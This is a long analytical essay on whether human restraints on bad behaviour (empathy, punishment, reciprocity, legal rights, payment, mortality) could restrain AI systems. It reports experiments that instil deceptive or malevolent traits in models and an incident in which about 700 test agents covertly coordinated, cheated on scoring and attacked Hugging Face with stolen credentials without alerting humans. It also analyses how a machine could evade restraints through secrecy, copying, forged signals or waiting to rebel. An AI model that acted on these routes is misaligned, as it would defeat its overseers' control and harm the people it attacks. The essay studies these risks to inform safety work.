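In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues gave models a bad character on purpose. They first tested 318 people for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and measured their empathy, moral judgement and willingness to lie for gain. They then fine-tuned seven models on psychological questionnaires for these traits, with every question given its highest-scoring answer. The smallest training set had only 36 items, and none contained an instruction to lie or hurt anyone.

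| Measure | Original models | Machiavellian versions | Psychopathic versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding others' feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.84 |
| Not enjoying others' suffering (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Approved of harm that no moral theory would justify | 22% | 54% | 50% |
| Approved of harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Lies for gain, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.53 |

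This pattern resembles psychopathy, with cognitive empathy intact and affective empathy much reduced, but the empathy scores come from what the models wrote about themselves. Some of the other results may reflect random answers. A model that answered at random would, on average, approve of half the harmful acts and tell 1.5 lies out of 3, which is close to what several of these models did. Lulla and colleagues say that the training left the models with limited general usefulness and poor at following instructions. But random answers can't explain everything, since the models approved of harm for a greater good well over half of the time.

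The match with particular human personalities is also loose. The models scored highest on Machiavellianism whichever trait the researchers trained, which suggests they had learned to play a generally bad person. Lulla and colleagues point out that lying was associated with narcissism in both people and models. But when they used all their measures to predict people's narcissism, the predictions were less accurate for new participants than guessing the average.

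Crable says prompts alone can bring out such characters, while prompts for extreme kindness leave the models "kind of neutral", in Lulla's words. This may be partly because the models already scored 4.53 out of 5 for compassion before any fine-tuning, which left little room to improve. Crable compares their displays of sympathy to those of human sociopaths, who learn how to respond to feelings they don't share. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting the display, but human character is much harder to change than a model's.

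### Making "you" resemble "me"

Models that acquire a bad character so easily may also be able to acquire a better one. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took their idea from the kidney donors whose brains responded similarly to their own distress and to a stranger's. They trained language models so that the models processed questions about themselves and about somebody else in a similar way.

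The training used pairs of prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers recorded the activity in one layer of the network for each prompt and adjusted the network to reduce the difference:

*L* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity of unit *i* on the prompt about the model, *b*ᵢ is its activity on the prompt about Bob, and *n* is the number of units. The loss, *L*, is zero when the network responds identically to both prompts.

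The test scenario put the model in a house with Bob, in the role of someone who knew which room held an expensive object and wanted to steal it. The model had to recommend a room to Bob, and sending him to the cheap object counted as deception.

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
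| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When Bob and a model had seen an object in different places, at least 95 per cent of the model's answers about where Bob thought it was were correct. The models' general ability fell slightly or not at all. For the two larger models, the effect also carried over to a treasure hunt and an escape room, but Mistral still deceived its rival in 99.7 per cent of treasure hunts.

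The training and the main test were very similar, which weakens the result. A model asked which room to suggest to itself will presumably name the one with the valuable object, so training it to treat Bob's question the same way comes close to teaching it the honest answer. It is also doubtful whether greater overlap caused Gemma's honesty. The first measure of overlap across its layers did not change, and the researchers found an increase only in a different part of the network.

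Treating others like oneself also does not always amount to honesty or kindness. A host who loves peanuts and treats his guests exactly like himself could poison one who is allergic. In the test, the honest answer helps a burglar, and a person who felt for the owner of the house might well have lied to Bob. In Wyrick's small network, a shared representation of distress did not always lead to helping.

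Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on small simulated agents, whose behavior they could observe directly. One agent had information about which of two landmarks was the real goal and was rewarded for luring another agent to the false one. After overlap training, it moved much like an agent that had never been rewarded for deception, even though deception was still rewarded. Average overlap also distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones almost perfectly. This may be the more useful result, because inspectors could check a model for low overlap without relying on its answers. But the simulated agents had only two layers of 64 units each, and nobody had trained them to fool such an inspection.

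### Habits and motives

Researchers can easily change a model's character, but that doesn't prove it has no motives of its own. A drug changed how much Crockett's participants minded hurting a stranger, which doesn't mean they had never cared. Lockwood's experiments suggest that human restraint is also partly habit. Language models have something like such habits. Pretraining gives them many descriptions of people holding back, and post-training makes them act on those descriptions in the kinds of situation that it covers.

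Habit and concern lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A habit of refusing to blackmail executives gives a model no reason to refuse to falsify accounts, but a person who minds hurting others has a reason to refuse both. Anthropic's experiment with ethical advice is therefore the most encouraging of these results, because the model was trained only on other people's dilemmas yet behaved better when it was given its own opportunities to misbehave. The results so far are consistent with the model having acquired either something that works like concern or a better idea of what a good character would do.

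The restraints a model takes from human character would fail if it had a strong incentive to abandon that character. Anthropic tested whether good conduct survives further training by reward, and the models that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others. But the training tasks were meant to make models harmless, so the models never had to give up reward to behave well.

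## Punishment, reputation and dependence on others

People restrain themselves out of sympathy, but also because of what others can do to them. Thomas Hobbes based his argument in *Leviathan* (1651) on this fact. He observed that no one is so strong that he is safe from others, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. Hobbes thought this rough equality would make life without a government a war of everyone against everyone. But it also gives people a reason to accept rules, because nobody can expect to win that war permanently.

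In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that rules of justice are useful only when goods are moderately scarce, people are generous only up to a point, and nobody is strong enough to safely ignore other people's resentment. He imagined rational creatures who live among people but are too weak to resist them. Humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, Hume wrote, but justice would not apply, and the creatures could own nothing that their masters wanted. He thought animals were in this position, and that Europeans had been tempted to treat American Indians as if they were in it too.

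Many later philosophers reject Hume's view as an account of what the strong owe the weak. But as a prediction of how the strong behave, it is uncomfortably close to how people treat farm animals. People living with a much stronger machine would be in the position of the weaker creatures Hume describes, and would depend on the machine's gentleness.

### Reciprocity, reputation and punishment

Reciprocity is the simplest external restraint among rough equals. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour helping a stranger if the favour is a small burden to the helper, benefits the stranger a lot and is likely to be returned, and if the helper can refuse to help cheats again. Reputation extends this to people who will never meet again. In an experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski (2000), students gave money more often to people who had been generous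 to others, even though the recipients would have no chance to repay them.

Neither works well when many people share something, such as a fishery, because anyone who stops cooperating in response to one cheat also hurts everyone else. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether punishment can sustain cooperation in such cases. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round, to keep or to contribute to a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32. If one kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that student ended with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

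In half of the rounds, the students could also pay to punish one another, and each unit they spent took three from the target. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that no two students met twice, and a punisher therefore could not benefit if the target contributed more later. Yet 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average, and many said that free riders made them angry. More than three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while more than half contributed nothing in the last round without it.

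Punishment does not always favour cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment with students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). With punishment, average contributions reached 18 units out of 20 in Boston but were below 6 in Athens. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, students often punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. This was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion. Because the participants were students, the results are weak evidence about whole nations, but they show that people will use a power to punish against cooperators as well as cheats.

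The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that such experiments may exaggerate how often people accept a personal loss to punish others. Anthropologists find that people in small societies without police mostly respond to wrongdoers with gossip, ridicule or moving away, which puts very little burden on each person. When force is needed, the group usually acts together.

### How groups hold down the strong

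The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought this collective action explained why nomadic hunter-gatherers have no real chiefs. Chimpanzee groups have a dominant male, and Boehm believed people still had the urge to dominate. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that the rest of the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate them. They first mock or ignore him, and may go on to abandon, expel or even kill him. Weapons made this easier, because a man with a poisoned arrow doesn't need to be stronger than his target. When Boehm later surveyed 50 foraging societies, he found reports of executions in about half of them.

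Richard Lee recorded one such killing among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man called /Twi had killed several people, and the community ambushed him in daylight. All the men shot poisoned arrows at him as he lay dying. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears, so that everybody shared the responsibility. Relatives who wanted revenge would have had to take it on the whole camp.

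Wrangham thinks these executions changed human nature. According to *The Goodness Paradox*, groups killed hot-tempered bullies over some 300,000 years, and the survivors' descendants became less prone to reactive aggression, much as animals become tamer when breeders select for tameness. He points out that modern humans differ from earlier ones in some of the ways that dogs differ from wolves, including shorter faces and smaller teeth. If he is right, even the mildness that people now show without any threat of punishment originated in punishment.

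There are several objections to Wrangham's account of how killing bullies affected human genes. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued in 2019 that a Soviet experiment on foxes, the best-known evidence that tame animals share a set of physical changes, is unreliable because the foxes came from farms where breeders had already selected them. Brian Hare argues that humans became tame because friendliness was an advantage, which would not require any executions. No one knows how often prehistoric groups killed bullies, or whether they did so before the bullies had children. Boehm's account of how groups restrain a bully is better supported than Wrangham's, because anthropologists have seen or recorded groups doing this.

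Neither process transfers easily to a machine. /Twi had one body and lived among people who had known him for years. Developers who keep well-behaved models and discard the others are in a way selecting for tameness, but they rely on tests, which a model may recognise, whereas a band of hunter-gatherers would have been much harder to fool for a lifetime.

### When cooperation pays

A repeated prisoner's dilemma can be used to calculate when the threat of retaliation is enough to deter betrayal. In Albarracin and colleagues' game, each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed, while a player who betrayed a cooperator received 5. Suppose that, with these payoffs, each player cooperates until the other betrays and then never cooperates again, and let δ be the discount factor from one round to the next.

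A player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who betrays at once gets 5, and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. How long the players expect to live also affects δ. Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who both expect betrayal will betray each other however patient they are.

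The calculation assumes that the partner notices every betrayal, responds in the next round, recognises the traitor and can make the traitor worse off. Each of these assumptions might fail if the traitor is a capable machine.

Secrecy weakens the threat because an unnoticed betrayal goes unpunished. If the partner notices each betrayal with probability *q*, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). Speed also weakens the threat. A machine that can make *k* moves before a person responds can collect 5 points on each. It then has reason to cooperate only if δᵏ is at least 0.5, where δ now applies to one of the machine's moves.

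A self-sufficient machine loses less when the partnership ends. If it can then earn *P* in each round instead of 1, the condition for cooperation becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − *P*). As *P* approaches 3, the machine must value the next round almost as much as the current one. Above 3, no amount of patience is enough, because the machine earns more alone than by cooperating.

| Situation | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays |
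|---|---|
| The partner notices every betrayal and responds at once | 0.50 |
| The partner notices one betrayal in four | 0.80 |
| The machine makes ten moves before the partner responds | 0.93 |
| The machine can earn 2.5 per round alone | 0.80 |
| The machine can earn more than 3 per round alone | None |

Copying is worse in one respect, because a machine that can return under a new name never has to face the people it has betrayed. If it finds a trusting new partner every round, it gets 5 points each time instead of 3, and again no discount factor makes cooperation the better strategy. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem among internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They concluded that communities have to distrust newcomers somewhat until they earn trust, which is unfair to honest newcomers. Another remedy is to hold all copies of a model responsible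 for what any one of them does. That would work if the copies care about each other or share a goal, but a copy that cares only about itself would still have a reason to cheat.

Machines might also make some betrayals easier to catch. Software can keep complete logs and inspect them far faster than a human auditor can. But whoever relies on the logs must be sure the machine can't alter them.

Most people are far from self-sufficient. A surgeon depends on farmers, electricians and the people who make her gloves, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. AI systems now depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which gives people some power over them. As robots took over that work, people would lose some of this power, and the systems would have less reason to cooperate.

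### Legal duties and rights for machines

Because of courts and police, human cooperation depends less on whether two people will meet again. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose extending legal duties to machines. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they want developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal acts even when these would benefit the people the agents work for. The analogy is with human employees, who remain responsible for crimes they commit on an employer's orders.

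A court can fine the company, but the threat of punishment can't deter a program unless the program already has something it doesn't want to lose. A law-following machine would therefore have to obey the law mainly because of how its makers trained it, and training it to obey reliably is as hard as training it to be kind. The law does give developers a more definite target than kindness, since legislatures and courts have already written down many rules.

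But those rules have gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that acts that are harmless when people do them may become harmful at a machine's speed or scale. Many trading agents could learn to get around rules meant to stop human traders from manipulating a market. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, and lawyers have no settled way to establish a machine's intention.

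Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems legal rights to protect humans. They expect that, by default, human-level AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, they argue, people and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to permanently disable or destroy the other, although both would lose heavily from the conflict. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, the two sides could make many small trades instead. Each trade would be one round of a repeated game, and a side that attacked would lose the later trades.

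According to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, giving AIs a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection many countries give animals, would do little to prevent conflict between AIs and humans. That is plausible, because such a right gives neither side anything to gain from future dealings with the other.

The argument that dependence on others would restrain a machine is strongest while the machine still needs people. Economists reply that even a machine that was better at everything would gain from trading with people, because it could leave them the tasks at which its advantage is smallest. This assumes that the machine has to trade for what it wants. If it could take people's land and power stations more easily than it could trade for them, it would have no reason to trade. Contract law would not stop it unless the state were stronger than the machine.

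*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI system legal ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and of the computers it needs to run. People could not take these away, just as they can't take away another person's right to their own body. One objection is that a superintelligence might sign such a contract while it was weak and break it later. *Against Coercion* answers that machines would also want the contract as protection from one another. That might be true of machines with rival goals and similar strength, though they could also protect each other without protecting people. The paper does not settle how the law should count machines that can copy themselves, which is a problem if each copy has property rights. Owning its computers would also make a machine more self-sufficient, giving it less reason to cooperate in the repeated game.

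Other critics worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous machine. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts balance conflicting rights all the time. It reviews existing law and finds no substantive obstacle to an off-switch for an AI system with rights, provided there are fair procedures for using it. But a fair hearing takes time, and a machine that expects to lose could use that time to escape.

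### Paying a machine not to rebel

Human employees rarely try to seize their employer's business, partly because most would rather have a safe salary than a small chance of a fortune. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley suggest that this caution is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. They propose training machines to have it too, in case the machines end up with bad goals.

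An agent is risk-averse about money if each further dollar is worth less to it than the one before. MacAskill and Thornley recommend the utility function

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−α*x*)

where *x* is the agent's wealth and α measures its caution. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1, but never passes it, however rich the agent becomes.

Suppose α is 0.1 and people offer the machine a sure payment of 10, which has a utility of 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. If the machine rebels, it either wins a prize so large that its utility is practically 1, or ends up with nothing. The expected utility of rebelling is therefore practically equal to the chance of success, so the machine takes the payment if that chance is 50 per cent and rebels if it is 70 per cent. An even larger prize would not change either choice. Raising the payment to 20 increases its utility to about 0.86, and the machine then turns down the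 70 per cent chance as well.

A machine that valued every dollar equally would be far more expensive to pay off. If it had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to persuade it not to try.

The machine also has to believe that people will pay. In Forethought's main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the machine thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise. An offer of about $394 is enough, because

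0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × 394)) ≈ 0.5001

At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A machine with an α 10,000 times smaller would want about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, and its work might still be worth that much. Too much caution would be dangerous in a different way, because an extremely cautious machine would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394.

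MacAskill and Thornley would pay every copy of a machine, because nobody can be sure that the copies care about each other's money as much as their own. If they did, paying one copy would be enough.

The proposal fails when the machine thinks rebellion is safer than trusting people to pay. With α at 0.01, a guaranteed $800 has a utility of about 0.9997, so this machine would accept it unless it were more than 99.97 per cent certain of taking over. But if it thinks people are only 90 per cent likely to pay, no offer has an expected utility above 0.90, and it would prefer a 91 per cent chance of taking over. MacAskill and Thornley concede that extremely powerful machines may be that confident. They hope to employ earlier, weaker machines to help make the later ones safe.

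Byrnes doubts that this plan would work for the most important job, which is advising people on how to stop somebody else from building a superintelligence that would destroy everyone, the machine included. People can't tell whether a cautious machine's advice is good until it is too late. In the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, Byrnes says the machine can rebel, give honest advice that people may reject, or give bad advice that they will like. If rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, honest advice is better for the machine only if people are more than 50 per cent likely to accept it. Wanting the payment very badly doesn't make the machine more honest, because the surest way to earn it is to tell people what they want to hear.

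Thornley answers that Byrnes has assumed the wrong payment scheme. People would pay the machine a wage for doing as they asked, whether or not they took its advice, and add a bonus later if they survived and found that the advice had been good. Flattery would then earn the machine nothing extra, while honest advice would give it a chance of the bonus. The wage also makes failure less bad for the machine. In Thornley's example, honest advice ends in catastrophe 99 per cent of the time and rebellion does so 50 per cent of the time. The machine should still prefer honesty if it has at least a 49.5 per cent chance of turning its wages into something it values, such as paperclips, before the catastrophe. Only half of the 99 per cent then counts as a total loss.

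This is a good answer as long as people control the machine's income. Byrnes has also pointed out that a machine working freely, with many businesses and bank accounts of its own, has no particular reason to care about one employer's $500. Like the other restraints in the repeated game, the offer works only while the machine depends on people.

Nobody knows yet whether such caution would persist outside training. Developers can test a machine with small sums, but they can't test it with a real chance to take over the world. Thornley reports that in small experiments, models trained to be cautious with low stakes were often cautious with high stakes too, though far from always.

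### Whether machines restrain one another

If people become too weak or slow to restrain machines, other machines might do it for them, as Boehm's hunter-gatherers together restrained bullies stronger than any one of them. An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, is unusually detailed evidence on whether machines would do this. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and many of them had impossible tasks.

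*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research found at OpenAI. An agent with an impossible task had noticed that it could leave messages for others in the names of folders on a shared server. About 1,200 agents found this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They spent most of their effort looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for data on its servers that might show how ExploitGym scored their work.

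Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. They often understood that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike Milgram's participants, who could say that a scientist had told them to go on, these agents could mostly cite only what the others were doing.

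Few agents objected to the attack. METR describes one that recognised it as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third found a way to send email and asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A fourth, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third obeyed.

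A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as the proper authority.

The agents had most of the means people use to restrain one another. They assigned tasks, recognised each other's ownership of shared files, kept promises and announced vetoes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR noticed almost no free-riding. Agents near the end of their runs gave up their own chance of success to try risky experiments for the others, sometimes after considerable pressure to honour a commitment.

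A self-interested player in a repeated game would not do that, because it would have no later rounds to be rewarded in. The agents were loyal to their group, and their loyalty made the attack more effective. Choi and Bowles found a similar combination of generosity within a group and hostility toward outsiders in their simulation. Cooperation among machines therefore does not protect people unless the machines count people as members of the group.

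The case has limits as evidence. Only agents that found the board had the choice, and they were a small minority of those OpenAI had started. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one unusually persistent research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attackers did not make 700 independent decisions. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. A mixture of models from different companies might have refused more often. The successful veto also suggests that open dissent can work among agents, as it did in Milgram's laboratory when other "teachers" refused to go on.

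In the end the restraint came from outside. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the others the next day. The investigators then had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine test. METR found no sign that the copies had lied, but could not rule it out.

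## Death and limited lifespan as restraints

A powerful enough person can ignore sympathy and escape punishment, but even an absolute ruler eventually dies. Death could restrain people by limiting how much power one person can build up and by forcing somebody else to take over. It may also make people cautious, because they have a life to lose, or make them care about those who will outlive them. These effects need separate tests, because evidence that death removes tyrants doesn't show that mortality makes people behave better while they are alive.

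### When rulers and scientists die

Death matters most as a restraint on rulers whom nothing else has stopped. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), the political scientist Erica Frantz says that rivals sometimes overthrow a dictator in his uncertain early years, before he has purged them, but that after twenty years in office he is most likely to leave by dying. To that extent, death limits what one person can accumulate.

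But a dictator's regime usually outlives him, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016). They studied the 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the same group still held power under the same rules one year later in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per cent. So about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year. Of those, 70 per cent gave way to a new autocracy, so only about three of the deaths led quickly to democracy.

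When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43 per cent of regimes lasted another year. This doesn't prove that death stabilises a regime, because people who stage a coup or a revolt are often trying to change how the country is run. The autocrats who died in office had also ruled for 16 years on average, compared with 7 for the others, so most had already dealt with their rivals. The officials around a dead dictator have a strong reason to agree on a successor, because they want to keep their privileges. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice since 1994.

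But a regime can survive its leader's death and still govern very differently. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, compared economic growth in the five years before and after 57 national leaders died of illness or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent after his death. Across the sample, growth changed more after these deaths than it normally did in the same countries, and the effect came from the deaths of autocrats. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference, presumably because parties and parliaments had limited what each leader could do.

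But the average change was close to zero. Death removes competent rulers as well as disastrous ones, so it limits how long a bad ruler can do damage but doesn't make the next ruler any better.

Jones and Olken later compared assassinations with failed attempts in *Do Assassinations Change History?* (NBER, 2008). A country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. This is compatible with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's result, because rulers' deaths can make democracy more likely and still leave most regimes in place.

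Succession forced by a ruler's death can also be violent. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 European states over 800 years and found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, as Opalo reports in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. The risk fell when the eldest son inherited automatically. A clear rule of succession therefore makes a ruler's death safer for everyone else, but also helps his family stay in power.

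Death can open a field to newcomers even where nobody has been abusing power. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared the scientists' narrow subfields with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. The increase among these outsiders was largest, at about 38 per cent, for papers in the top 1 per cent by citations.

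Few of the stars seem to have used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a star was enough to discourage them. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators still controlled access to funding or publication. The study covers only the life sciences, and it can't show whether retirement would have done as much good as death. But an AI system that never died, and that most researchers trusted, might also discourage rival ideas, even if it had no wish to suppress them.

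### Why a short life can weaken restraint

Someone who may not be alive next year has less reason to protect a friendship or a reputation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperation could pay only if the discount factor, δ, was at least 0.5. Part of δ is patience, ρ, which says how much a player values a payoff one round later if they are sure to receive it. The other part is the chance of surviving to the next round, *s*:

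δ = ρ × *s*

Suppose a player's patience is 0.95. With a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is high enough for cooperation. With a 50 per cent chance, δ is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is too low. Cooperation needs a survival chance of at least about 53 per cent. A partner's death also ends the relationship, so δ must be calculated from the chance that both players survive. If each has a 70 per cent chance, both survive 49 per cent of the time and δ is only about 0.47.

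In theory, a fixed date of death restrains people less than a random one. If two players in a repeated game know which round is the last, both betray in it, because neither can punish the other afterwards. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they betray in that one too, and so on back to the first. People rarely reason this strictly, but an approaching end does seem to matter. Using audits of Brazilian towns, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) that mayors who could stand for re-election stole 27 per cent less than those who could not.

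The best-known evidence on actual lifespans is a 1997 study of Chicago by Margo Wilson and Martin Daly. Male life expectancy in the city's neighbourhoods ranged from 54 to 77 years, even excluding deaths from homicide, and homicide rates were much higher where lives were shorter. Wilson and Daly suggested that young men who don't expect to live long take more risks. But poverty could cause both the early deaths and the violence, so the correlation only weakly supports this explanation. Jones and Olken's results add no further support. If old rulers became reckless as death approached, economic growth would probably improve more after an old ruler's death than after a younger one's, but the leader's age did not predict the change in growth.

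People look both ways before crossing a road because a car could kill them today. This caution comes from vulnerability, which is often confused with mortality. A limited lifespan adds nothing to it and, if anything, makes caution less worthwhile, because a person who could live for ten thousand years would lose far more in a fatal car crash than a person of ninety.

A long life could still make a machine more dangerous, because a patient machine can wait for a better chance to rebel. Suppose a machine has a 20 per cent chance of seizing a prize worth 100 if it tries now, and a 90 per cent chance if it waits 50 rounds. Trying now is worth 20. If the discount factor δ is 0.99, waiting is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 90, or about 54, so the machine waits. If δ is 0.95, waiting is worth only about 7, so it tries at once. A short-lived machine would therefore have more reason to rebel early, when people would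 have a better chance of stopping it.

### Whether thinking about death makes people kinder

Knowing that they will die might make people care more about those they leave behind. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues tested this idea in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012). People usually set aside less for others in the future than for others in the present, but participants who had just been reminded of death did the reverse. The researchers attribute this to a wish to leave a legacy.

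Less encouragingly, terror management theory predicts that reminding people of death will make them defend their own culture more strongly and dislike those who criticise it. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed the theory in the 1980s from the anthropologist Ernest Becker's argument that much of culture is a defence against the fear of death. On this view, belonging to a nation or religion offers a kind of survival because the group will outlast its members. In an early experiment, judges who had answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455 for an imaginary prostitute, compared with $50 for judges who had not.

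In a typical later experiment, Americans wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat a well-known 1994 version with more than 2,200 participants in 21 American laboratories. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had helped to design, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations in the predicted direction, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

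Defenders of the theory objected that Klein and colleagues had departed from their own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When the defenders left these laboratories out, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to exclude, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. The defenders' result therefore seems to depend on a particular choice of rules. The timing may also have mattered, because the laboratories collected their data around the 2016 election of Donald Trump, and one of the original researchers had said that he or she would not run the study then.

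The failure probably doesn't mean that participants ignored the reminder. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a study across 22 laboratories in 11 countries, found that writing about one's own death brings death-related words to mind more easily than writing about dental pain does. It did not test whether writing about death makes people hostile. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed more than 600 studies and concluded that some of the reported effects are real, but that they vary a great deal, many may be spurious, and researchers should expect a fairly small effect in future studies.

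Thinking about death therefore looks like a poor restraint. According to terror management theory, it makes people less kind to outsiders, and if the theory is wrong, it may do very little. Wade-Benzoni's more hopeful finding relies on similar reminders in small experiments, so it deserves the same doubt. None of these studies test how people are affected by knowing all their lives that they will die, because there is no comparison group of people who expect to live forever.

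### Giving machines an expiry date

In *Apoptotic Computing* (2011), the computer scientist Roy Sterritt proposes a form of mortality for software, in which programs would shut down unless they regularly received permission to continue. The name comes from apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction of a living cell. Many cells destroy themselves by default unless other cells keep signaling them to stay alive. People could stop a runaway program by withholding permission, whereas an ordinary off-switch requires somebody to reach the program.

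Copying is the main weakness of this scheme. Suppose a program makes a million copies of itself, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of losing its timer through an error or tampering. About ten copies would then keep running after the rest had stopped, and any further copies would come from them. Cancer develops partly in this way, from cells that no longer destroy themselves when they should. A capable machine could also forge the signal, or write a successor that didn't need it.

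A machine's expiry date is more like a term limit than like death, because it is a rule that somebody has to enforce. China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could stand again. Neither man can escape death, but a machine that could rewrite its own code might remove its expiry date.

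Designers could limit how far ahead a machine's goals reach instead of limiting its life. A robot whose only goal is to have coffee on the table by noon gains nothing from power it would acquire in the afternoon. This rules out many long schemes, but the robot could still do harm before noon, and it would give no weight to anything that happens later. It might leave the stove on. It might also build a helper to get the coffee made in time without giving the helper a deadline, and the helper would still be running the next day. A short deadline also limits a fast machine less than it would limit a person, because the machine can do far more in an hour.

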